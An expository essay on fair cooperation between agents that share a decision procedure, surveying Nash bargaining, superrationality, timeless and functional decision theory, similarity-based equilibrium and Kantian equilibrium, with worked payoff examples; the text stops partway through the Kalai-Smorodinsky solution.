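# Fair Cooperation from a Shared Decision Procedure, Without an Arbiter

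## The question and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Decision theory is the study of how a single agent should choose. The problem of fair cooperation from a shared decision procedure belongs to both. Suppose two agents run the same program, but each starts with its own goal and its own place in the situation, and works only for that goal. They can obtain a gain only if they agree how to divide it. Each wants a larger share, there is no judge to decide, and the program contains no rule of fair division.

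The question is whether agents with a shared procedure can reach a fair division without an arbiter. A shared procedure is one decision rule that every agent runs for itself, with its own preferences and position as inputs. An arbiter is anything beyond the agents' own maximising that picks one outcome among several they could all sustain. A human judge is an arbiter in this sense, and so is an axiom, an oracle or a convention such as driving on the right.

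Agents who know that they reason exactly alike can expect each other to reach the same conclusion. In some games this expectation, the idea behind superrationality, is enough to make them cooperate. But "the same conclusion" has a clear meaning only when the agents' positions mirror each other. If one agent contributes more to the deal or values money differently, it is much less obvious what it would mean for both to do the same thing.

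### Utility, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, explains the idea with a Mr. Smith, who might expect to get a new Buick, a new Cadillac, or one of the two depending on a coin toss. If Smith can rank all such prospects consistently, they can be assigned numbers so that the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. If *u* represents Smith's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, comparing Smith's numbers with Jones's doesn't show which of them is better off.

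The best-known game in the field is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these utilities, with the first player's number first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

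A player gains one unit by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Yet both players prefer 3 each to 1 each. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could improve it for one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, but the other three outcomes are. They include the two in which one player gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so Pareto optimality guarantees very little fairness. The game is also symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the players swap places.

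An equilibrium can fail to be Pareto optimal even when the agents' interests mostly align, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is that lower number, plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower level, or of 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does better by dropping to 5. This undercutting continues until both pick 0 and get 2, which is the only equilibrium.

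### Dividing a gain

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose actions. A bargaining problem consists only of the outcomes that the agents could agree on and what happens if they don't agree. Kandasamy's university lecture slides, *Cooperative Game Theory*, give the example of an employer who can make $20 on her own and a worker who can make $10 on her own. Together they can make $100. The pair (20, 10) is the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. The employer won't accept less than $20, and the worker won't accept less than $10. A contract that paid them $45 each would give both at least their minimum, but it would still be a poor contract because $10 of the $100 would go to neither of them.

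*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a two-person bargaining problem as a compact convex set *S* of points in the plane, together with a point *s* in *S*. Each point in *S* is the pair of utilities the two agents would get from some feasible agreement, and *s* is the disagreement point. "Compact" means, roughly, that the set is bounded and includes its edge. "Convex" means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points, which holds because the agents can toss a weighted coin to choose between two agreements. A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one outcome to every such problem.

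Much depends on whether the agents can pay each other. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack each own a few objects (a book, a ball, a pen, a knife and so on) and value them differently. Without money, they can only barter. The trade that satisfies Nash's axioms, a set of conditions on a reasonable bargain, leaves Bill 12 units ahead and Jack 5. Bill's units and Jack's are unrelated, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more.

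Suppose Bill and Jack can also pay each other money, and the same numbers give the cash value of each object to each man. The best they can do is to move every object to whoever values it more, which on Nash's figures creates a total gain of 18. Bill gives Jack the book and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill then has the whole gain and Jack has none, so Bill pays Jack 9 and each gains 9. This is the case of transferable utility, in which agents can pass value to one another one for one, as with money that all value linearly. They can first make the total as large as possible and then divide it. Where utility is not transferable, they have to decide what to do and who benefits in a single step.

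Here is a small example of the harder kind. Ann and Bo can split 100 coins, including fractions of a coin, but neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Ann's utility is the number of coins she gets, and Bo's is the square root of the number he gets.

| Coins for Ann | Coins for Bo | Ann's utility | Bo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
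| 19 | 81 | 19 | 9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Bo's square-root utility means that he dislikes risk. He is indifferent between 25 coins for certain and an even chance of all 100 or nothing, while Ann would want 50 for certain to give up the same gamble. They can transfer coins freely, but this doesn't transfer utility at a fixed rate, because every coin is worth one unit to Ann, whereas Bo's first coin is worth one unit to him and his hundredth about a twentieth of one.

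Every split that uses up the coins is Pareto optimal, so requiring Pareto optimality rules out almost nothing. It does rule out tossing a coin for the whole pile, which many people would call fair, because Ann and Bo both do better if Ann gets 60 coins and Bo gets 40. The toss is worth 50 to Ann and 5 to Bo, while the split is worth 60 to Ann and about 6.3 to Bo.

Choosing the outcome with the largest total utility does not help either. With the current numbers, Bo gets a quarter of one coin. Multiplying his utilities by 10 does not change his preferences, but it gives him 25 coins, and multiplying them by 20 instead gives him all 100.

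### Efficiency, enforcement and selection

People often conflate three tasks when they discuss cooperation: reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome, making the agents stick to it, and choosing among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Solving one may not solve the others.

When the players of the prisoner's dilemma end with 1 each, the outcome is inefficient. Parfit's hitchhiker isolates a different problem, enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, describes the case in a 2009 online post, *Timeless Decision Theory*. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver, expert at reading faces, offers a lift to town in return for $100 on arrival. But the traveller is selfish too and will have no motive to pay once they reach town. The driver sees this and drives off. They agree on the price, and both would be better off with the deal, but they have no way to make the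 promise binding.

Selection can remain open when the other two tasks are done. Suppose that Ann and Bo each write down a claim in secret, and that each receives it if the two claims add up to no more than 100 coins. If Ann writes 70 and Bo writes 30, neither can gain by changing: a higher claim wrecks the deal and a lower one gives coins away. The same is true of 30 and 70, of 99 and 1, and of every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. All of these are Nash equilibria and all are Pareto optimal. No outside enforcement is necessary, and still nothing in the game favours one of them over another. (Claims of 100 and 100 are an equilibrium as well, and a dreadful one.)

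The lack of a unique equilibrium matters in practice. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each player may play its part in an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. For example, Ann and Bo might each claim 60 and both get nothing.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post also thought the hard part was finding a division that everyone accepts as fair, since programs that read each other's source code could enforce any such division. Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in the same online discussions, reached a similar view in the comments on *Freaky Fairness*, his post about such programs. He expected games without transferable utility to have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, with no clear way to tell which is better.

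### Two senses of fair

The word "fair" has two meanings in this literature, and they can lead to different divisions. One meaning is what an impartial judge would approve. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, another essay by Yudkowsky, three people find an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky's answer is a third each. Zaire's desire for the whole pie doesn't affect that answer, and neither would his skill at haggling.

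The other meaning is a division that reflects the parties' bargaining power. By a "fair bargain", Nash means what two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill would both expect to agree on. In the example of the employer and the worker, an equal split of the $70 they gain by working together leaves the employer with $55 and the worker with $45. If the worker could earn nothing on her own, the same rule would give her only $40 for the same work. A judge might well see no reason to cut her pay, but a bargainer would, because she now has more to lose if the talks fail.

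Even in the bargaining sense, not every outcome counts as fair. A fair outcome depends only on what the parties can achieve, what they prefer and what they can fall back on, not on bluffing or superior cunning. A shared procedure seems better suited to this sense than to the judge's, because agents that run the same program are equally skilled by construction, and an agent that maximises its own utility has no evident reason to care what a judge would think. In the 100-coin example, a judge might refuse to give Bo fewer coins because he dislikes risk, but that wouldn't settle whether Ann could use his dislike of risk to her advantage when they bargain.

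### Two approaches

Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. In Kandasamy's description, players make binding agreements with each other instead of choosing actions, and the problem is how to divide the value they create together. The theorist writes down axioms, which are properties that a good division should have, such as Pareto optimality or equal treatment of players in equal positions, and works out which rules satisfy them all. Enforcement is therefore assumed, efficiency is usually an axiom, and the other axioms determine which efficient division is chosen. The method gives exact answers, but different axioms give different answers, and Kandasamy tells students that there is no single correct one. The axioms also act as an arbiter unless they follow from the agents' own reasons, and an agent that cares only for its own utility may ask why it should accept them.

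The equilibrium approach allows only those reasons. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without forming coalitions, and counts an outcome as stable only if nobody gains by departing from it alone. It uses no judge and no fairness axiom. The drawback is that a game may have a single bad equilibrium, like the prisoner's dilemma, or a continuum of equilibria, like the game of secret claims. The idea of a shared procedure is a version of this approach in which the agents also know that they all decide by the same rule, and each can take that into account. How far that knowledge can determine which outcome they select is an open question.

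Both approaches took their modern form in the early 1950s, largely through the work of John Nash. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nash, John Forbes (born 1928)*, he formally separated cooperative from non-cooperative models, pioneered ways of relating the two, and gave the first bargaining solution characterised by axioms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations in which threats play a role. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) compared Nash's theory with those of the economists Zeuthen and Hicks.

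The question about a shared procedure is much newer. It arose in online discussions of decision theory from 2009, among people who wondered how artificial agents that know each other's source code should play. Yudkowsky's post from that year was part of those discussions. His theory could handle the prisoner's dilemma because the problem is symmetrical, so each agent can expect the other to make the same choice. He had no general method for many agents with asymmetrical choices, and he asked his readers for one.

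## Cooperation between agents that reason alike

In 1983 the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter asked twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them not to confer and to care only about their own winnings.

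Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that a perfectly rational player would send C. His argument has four steps:

1. All the players are in the same situation. They face the same payoffs, have the same information and rely on reasoning alone, and each knows this about the others.
2. If reasoning settles what one player in this situation should do, it settles it for all of them.
3. The players will therefore all choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are all C and all D.
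4. Each player gets $57 from all C and $19 from all D, so each should choose C.

In a table of payoffs, the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice lie on the diagonal. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) turns the argument into a definition. A Hofstadter equilibrium of a symmetric game is an outcome on the diagonal that gives each player a payoff at least as high as any other diagonal outcome does. Players in a symmetric game get the same payoff when they all act alike, so they agree about which of these outcomes is best. Their shares are equal because the game is symmetric, so no player has to care about equality.

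The argument depends mostly on step 2. Hofstadter compares the choice to arithmetic: two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. But the prisoner's dilemma, unlike division, may not have one right answer. His friend Bob Wolf, a logician, called it a paradox with no rational solution, then said he would "therefore" defect. Hofstadter objected that the "therefore" was unjustified. He seems right about that, but if Wolf was right about the paradox, Hofstadter can't get to step 3 either.

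The players must also rely on each other's rationality, rely on the others relying on it, and so on indefinitely. Hofstadter calls reasoners in this relationship superrational. Wolf invented a game that shows how fragile the relationship can be. Twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who didn't get nothing. Because the players reason alike, one who has a slight doubt has to assume that the other nineteen have it too, which makes pushing look safer and increases the doubt.

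Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors argued that their choice could not affect anyone else's. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted that a third of the group would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He had assumed that the others would share his hesitation, but not that they would resolve it with the same calculation.

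The argument applies only to players who all accept it and expect the others to accept it, so these results don't refute it. They suggest that people rarely meet that condition. Agents that know they all run the same program could meet it because of how they are built.

### Symmetric games that need a coin

Superrational players may also randomise. If both players of Hofstadter's game cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars. This amount increases up to *p* = 1, so randomising doesn't help them.

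Randomizing does help in another of Hofstadter's games, the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, which one of them can claim by telegram only if none of the others sends one. Nobody wins if they all send telegrams or if none of them do. The best common policy is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38% of the time, which gives each player a chance of nearly 2%. Hofstadter insists that a player who rolls a different number and sends a telegram anyway never really adopted the policy. A single lottery among the twenty would always produce a winner, giving each player a 5% chance.

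The game of Chicken has the same feature in a milder form. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Fourny uses these payoffs:

| | Second driver goes straight | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

On the diagonal, swerving is best and gives each driver 2. Tossing a coin to decide who goes straight would also give each an average of 2, so it wouldn't help. But suppose going straight past a driver who swerves gives 5 instead of 3. If the drivers randomise separately, they do best by going straight a quarter of the time, which gives each an average of 2.25. If they watch the same coin, and the first driver goes straight on heads while the second swerves, with the roles reversed on tails, each averages 3. Neither gains by ignoring the result, because the driver who has to swerve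 gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing.

The coin is an arbiter in the sense used here, since the drivers can't work out which of them should go straight by maximising alone. It is a fairly harmless one, because both drivers have the same chances before it lands, though afterwards one has 5 and the other has 1.

### What "the same procedure" can mean

The clearest case of agents reasoning alike is an agent facing an exact copy of itself in a symmetric position. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) mentions a thought experiment by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person plays both sides of a game, taking a drug after the first move to forget it. It is hard to see how such a player could outwit the other side.

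Agents may also run the same code on different inputs, in which case their outputs can differ. In a symmetric game, the inputs match when the players' roles are swapped, so selfish agents with different goals can still count as copies for this purpose. In the 100-coin example, the inputs don't match because Ann's copy receives a utility function that is linear in coins and Bo's receives a square-root function. The two copies may therefore produce different claims even if both work perfectly.

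A still weaker assumption is that the agents are similar. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2022) study players who each submit a policy for a game. Before acting, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

In their simplest example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). Each player's policy consists of a threshold. The policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate.

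Suppose one of them lowers her threshold to 0.9. Both players then see a difference of 0.1 plus noise, so she defects 20% of the time and her opponent, whose threshold is still 1, defects 10% of the time. Defecting gains her one unit whatever her opponent does, for an average gain of 0.2. But she loses 3 units whenever her opponent defects, for an average loss of 0.3. She does better to keep her threshold at 1, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium between the two players who chose the policies.

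Oesterheld and colleagues' main result is much more general. They prove that any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, provided each player gets at least its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore also choose how the payoffs are divided, even if the division is lopsided. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, there can be an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and gets 4/3, while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time and gets 7/3.

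Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such results with a second theorem, which covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. The measure of difference must treat the players alike, must be lowest between copies, and must reveal little about very different policies. Under these conditions, if one equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other, it gives them equal payoffs. Otherwise, the player with the lower payoff could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

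They also tried this with neural networks, in a more complex prisoner's dilemma where the payoff is −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. Networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. When the networks were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only a few hundredths. This is good evidence that agents can learn to cooperate based on similarity, though only in a symmetric game.

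### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in a 2010 paper of the same name. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation, which may be running in several places at once. It considers what would happen if that computation had one output or another. When the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, both players get 3 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so the agent cooperates. The paper presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

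A correlation between a choice and an outcome isn't enough to guide a decision. The paper describes a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. Chewing gum is therefore evidence of having the gene, but a timeless agent still chews it for the protection, since its decision does not determine its genes. The agent cooperates with its copy, however, because the same computation produces both moves.

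Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he could make this work only where the other party's behaviour is a function of one's own choice alone. Sometimes the problem specifies that function, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver gives the traveller a lift if he predicts that the traveller will pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the function comes from symmetry, since two players who reason alike make the same choice.

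Without either of these, he ran into a regress. I don't want to cooperate merely because I predict you will cooperate, since I could then exploit you. I want to cooperate only if your cooperation depends on mine. But you want the same thing, so your choice depends on whether my choice depends on yours, and mine depends on whether yours depends on that. Symmetry ends the regress, because each agent can assume the other will reach the mirror image of its own conclusion. He asked his readers how to resolve the regress without symmetry.

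### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist evaluates an action by what it causes, and so thinks Hofstadter's players make an elementary mistake. My choice does not cause yours. Whether you have cooperated or defected, I get more by defecting, so I should defect. Philosophers call this a dominance argument.

Hofstadter agrees that there is no causal link. He imagines that the other players' answers are already in envelopes on the table. If I work out that 507 divided by 13 is 49, then catch my error and write 39, the answers in the envelopes don't change, but I now expect them to be 39. In the same way, if good reasoning leads me to D, I should expect to find Ds. Fourny's version of the reply is that the dominance argument assumes the other player would have made the same choice even if I had chosen differently. The absence of a causal link doesn't establish that assumption, and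 the assumption is false for exact copies.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal view against functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed as a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier theory. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended a given action. One of Schwarz's cases is a prisoner's dilemma between a selfish woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Functional decision theory recommends silence, and Schwarz calls its recommendations in this and similar cases "insane". He concedes that this is a clash of judgements, which neither side can settle from neutral premises.

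Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. The causal agent does better when both face exactly the same choice and everything else is fixed. Which agents do better over a lifetime depends on their surroundings, which might include someone who sets out to punish followers of functional decision theory. But Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better by following the theory in a world like ours, and that clones who stay silent serve less time than clones who confess. This concession matters more to the question of what agents with a shared procedure can achieve than which of them is rational.

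Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. Suppose the theory in fact recommends silence. To evaluate confessing, the agent must imagine that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false statement, so the agent needs some other account of what would follow, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as an open problem. Schwarz also asks whether the function would still give the same answer to one problem if it gave a different answer to another. Exact copies can ignore this question because they face the same problem, but Ann and Bo are in different positions. To predict Bo, Ann has to know how the output for his position would change if the output for hers did.

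His own proposal is to build causal agents who care about each other. If the woman cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence is never worse for her and sometimes better. This would produce cooperation, but only by changing what the agents want. It also requires someone to decide how much weight each agent should give the other's interests, which is much of what a theory of fair division should explain.

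Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by looking at the people who choose the policies. Each picks a policy knowing that the other's policy will respond to it. That influence is causal, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to object.

### Perfect prediction

Fourny extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric. He assumes that the players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever happened, including in situations that never arise. He also assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes and that nobody randomises. The solution, which he calls the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, comes from repeated elimination:

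1. For each player, find the payoff that each action guarantees, and take the highest of these.
2. Strike out every outcome that gives some player less than this amount. A player who foresaw such an outcome would have acted differently.
3. Work out the guarantees again, counting only the outcomes that remain, and repeat until nothing changes.

If one outcome survives, it is Pareto optimal. Here is one of Fourny's examples, with the row player's payoff first:

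| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Once the others are eliminated, Top and Left each have only (6, 8) remaining, so Top now guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8. Only (6, 8) gives both players at least these new amounts, and it is better for both than the game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6).

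The method uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so it never has to compare one player's utility with another's. It also isn't designed to be fair. In this example, the column player gets her favourite outcome and the row player gets his third choice, because of what each can guarantee at each stage.

The method fails in Chicken. The first round removes only the crash. Going straight then appears to guarantee each driver 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round eliminates everything. The same happens in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Fourny tested 12 million games with three actions per player and found a solution in about 9 million, so failure is not rare. Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes are both contests over who gets the better share, which is where a theory of fair division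 would be most useful.

### Superrational types

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, stay closer to Hofstadter. They call an action superrationally justifiable if every player likes the outcome where everyone takes it at least as much as any outcome where everyone takes some other action. A player has a superrational type if she is certain that the others share her type and will all take the same justifiable action. If only one action is justifiable, players of this type who act on their beliefs all choose it.

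The definition doesn't require equal payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, two players choose among *a*, *b* and *c*, and get nothing unless they match. Matching on *a* or *b* gives the first player 2 and the second 3, and matching on *c* gives them 2 each. Both *a* and *b* are justifiable even though the game is asymmetric, but only because neither player would rather match on anything else. The players still don't know which of the two to choose, so they could fail to match and get nothing.

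When interests do conflict, no action may be justifiable. In the version of the Battle of the Sexes that Tohmé and Viglizzo use, meeting at the boxing gives the players 2 and 1, meeting at the ballet gives them 1 and 2, and missing each other gives them nothing. One player wants both to choose boxing and the other wants both to choose ballet. Randomising with a common probability doesn't help, because one would set the probability of boxing at 1 and the other at 0. (The paper gives one third and two thirds, which are the worst values for each player, but its conclusion still holds.)

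What superrational players do depends on which actions count as "the same", so renaming the actions can change their behaviour even though it changes neither their options nor their preferences. Suppose we rename the actions in the Battle of the Sexes "go to my favourite" and "go to yours". The game is now symmetric and has a superrational solution, in which each player picks one of the two at random with equal probability. This is worth 0.75 to each, less than either would get by giving in to the other, while a shared coin would give each 1.5.

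### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer defines acting alike in a way that fits unequal contributions. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) states the definition for games in which each player chooses an amount, such as a contribution to a public good or a catch from a shared fishery. A set of choices is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer that everyone's amount be multiplied by the same factor. A Kantian player considers what would happen if everyone did 10% more, for example, whereas a Nash player considers changing only their own amount.

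Suppose two neighbours maintain a canal. Each unit of work is worth 1 to the first neighbour and 4 to the second, whoever does it. The effort of doing *x* units reduces a neighbour's payoff by *x*²/2. If each thinks only of the effect of his own work, they do 1 and 4 units. In the Kantian equilibrium they do 3 and 6. If both multiply these amounts by *a*, the first neighbour gets 9*a* − 4.5*a*² and the second gets 36*a* − 18*a*². Both are highest at *a* = 1, so neither neighbour wants them both to scale their work up or down.

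| | Work done | First neighbour's utility | Second neighbour's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1 and 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Kantian, scaled from zero | 3 and 6 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Kantian, scaled from the Nash levels | 2.59 and 6.52 | 5.76 | 15.17 |

The Kantian equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but the second neighbour gets the whole improvement, even though the first does three times as much work as before.

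The first neighbour could also refuse to take part. *Moral Geometry* (2026) pairs a Nash player with a Kantian player. If he keeps to 1 unit here, the second neighbour, applying her Kantian test, does about 4.83. He then gets 5.33, more than he would as a Kantian, and she gets 11.66, less than in the Nash equilibrium. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) finds that a Kantian's exposure to such free-riders depends on the reference point from which she scales.

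The last row of the table shows what happens if the neighbours scale only the work they do beyond the Nash levels of 1 and 4. This protects the second neighbour, because under her test she does no extra work if the first does none. The outcome is again Pareto optimal, but now both gain. An earlier paper, *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016), also points out that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo and on the rule by which actions change.

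The unit of measurement can matter as well as the starting point. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) builds on an exchange between Roemer and a critic, Sher, and shows that different descriptions of the same situation can lead to different Kantian outcomes. Relabeling the amounts can change a Kantian equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium, because 10% more hours may not be 10% more of something else we could count.

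The first neighbour prefers to scale from the Nash levels and the second prefers to scale from zero. The Kantian test doesn't determine which to use, so they would have to settle this disagreement before they could act alike.

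## Fairness fixed by axioms

The neighbours on the canal could settle their disagreement if they both accepted a rule for dividing gains. Cooperative game theory has many such rules, and theorists defend them with axioms. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) explains that the aim is to prove that a theorist's favourite rule satisfies the axioms, and preferably that no other rule does. If no other rule does, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the rule, even when the division it gives looks odd in a particular case.

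### Nash's four axioms

Nash's 1950 paper is the model for this kind of work. As before, *S* is the set of utility pairs that the agents can reach and *s* is the disagreement point. Write *f*(*S*, *s*) for the pair that the rule selects, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two utilities in it. In modern terms, the axioms are:

1. **Pareto optimality.** The agents don't leave gains unused. *S* contains no pair (*v*₁, *v*₂) with *v*₁ > *f*₁ and *v*₂ > *f*₂.
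2. **Scale invariance.** The zero and unit of an agent's utility make no difference to the agreement. If we replace every *u*₁ by *a*₁*u*₁ + *b*₁ and every *u*₂ by *a*₂*u*₂ + *b*₂, with *a*₁ and *a*₂ positive, then *f*₁ and *f*₂ change in the same way.
3. **Symmetry.** Agents in mirror-image positions get equal utility. If swapping the two coordinates leaves *S* unchanged, and *s*₁ = *s*₂, then *f*₁ = *f*₂.
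4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing agreements that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't affect their choice. If *S* is part of *T* and contains *f*(*T*, *s*), then *f*(*S*, *s*) = *f*(*T*, *s*).

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It selects the pair that maximises the product of the agents' gains, (*u*₁ − *s*₁)(*u*₂ − *s*₂), among those that leave neither agent worse off than disagreement. The rule is scale invariant. If the employer in Kandasamy's example counts her income in cents, every product becomes 100 times as large, and the same contract still has the largest product.

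Nash also argued for the fourth axiom on the grounds that if two rational people would settle on a certain bargain from a wide range of possibilities, they should be willing to agree in advance not to try for anything outside a narrower range that includes it. He took the symmetry axiom to mean that the two are equally skilled at bargaining, an interpretation that later writers disputed.

In the 100-coin example, disagreement gives both agents zero. If Ann gets *x* coins, the product is *x*√(100 − *x*), which is largest when its square, *x*²(100 − *x*), is largest. The derivative of the square, 200*x* − 3*x*², is zero at *x* = 66.7, so Ann gets 66.7 coins and Bo gets 33.3.

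The same example shows why the axioms leave no other answer:

1. Measure Ann's utility in units of 66.7 and Bo's in units of 5.77, so that the proposed split is worth 1 to each. Scale invariance permits this.
2. In these units, no split is worth more than 2 in total. An even split, for example, is worth 0.75 to Ann and 1.22 to Bo. If some agreement had a total above 2, mixing a small chance of it into the proposed split would push the product above 1, but 1 is already the maximum.
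3. Now imagine a larger problem, in which Ann and Bo could reach every pair of non-negative utilities that adds up to 2 or less. This problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give them 1 each.
4. The real problem is part of the imaginary one and contains the pair (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is the answer to the real problem too.

Ann and Bo never face the symmetric problem in step 3. The independence axiom carries the answer to that problem over to the one they do face. Someone could therefore insist on equal treatment in every symmetric case and still reject the 66.7 coins by rejecting independence.

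Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, applies the same arithmetic to the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over the tariff that the candidate may keep on European goods. If both sides' utilities are linear in the tariff, Nash's rule puts it halfway between the extremes. If the candidate's utility is a square root, the tariff falls to a third of the range. In general, the rule gives an agent more when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

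Without the symmetry axiom, Kıbrıs explains, the other three allow a family of rules that maximise (*u*₁ − *s*₁)^*p* (*u*₂ − *s*₂)^(1−*p*), where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the first agent's bargaining power. In the 100-coin example, Ann gets 200*p*/(1 + *p*) coins, which is 66.7 if *p* is a half, 50 if it is a third, and nearly all 100 if it is close to 1. Those three axioms alone are therefore compatible with any split.

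### Monotonicity in place of independence

Suppose the 100 coins come in two sealed bags of 50. Ann and Bo can take one bag each, give both bags to one of them, or draw lots among these options. Nash's rule gives them one bag each. Then they open the bags, and any split becomes possible. They have lost no options, and the most either could get is still 100 coins. But Nash's rule now gives Bo 33.3 coins instead of 50.

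Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with an axiom that prevents this. Let *a*₁ be the most the first agent could get from any agreement that leaves the second no worse off than disagreement, and define *a*₂ in the same way for the second agent. Under their monotonicity axiom, if *S* is part of *T* and *a*₁ is the same in both, the second agent must get at least as much in *T* as in *S*. The same holds with the agents swapped.

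Together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, this axiom again singles out one rule. It gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be:

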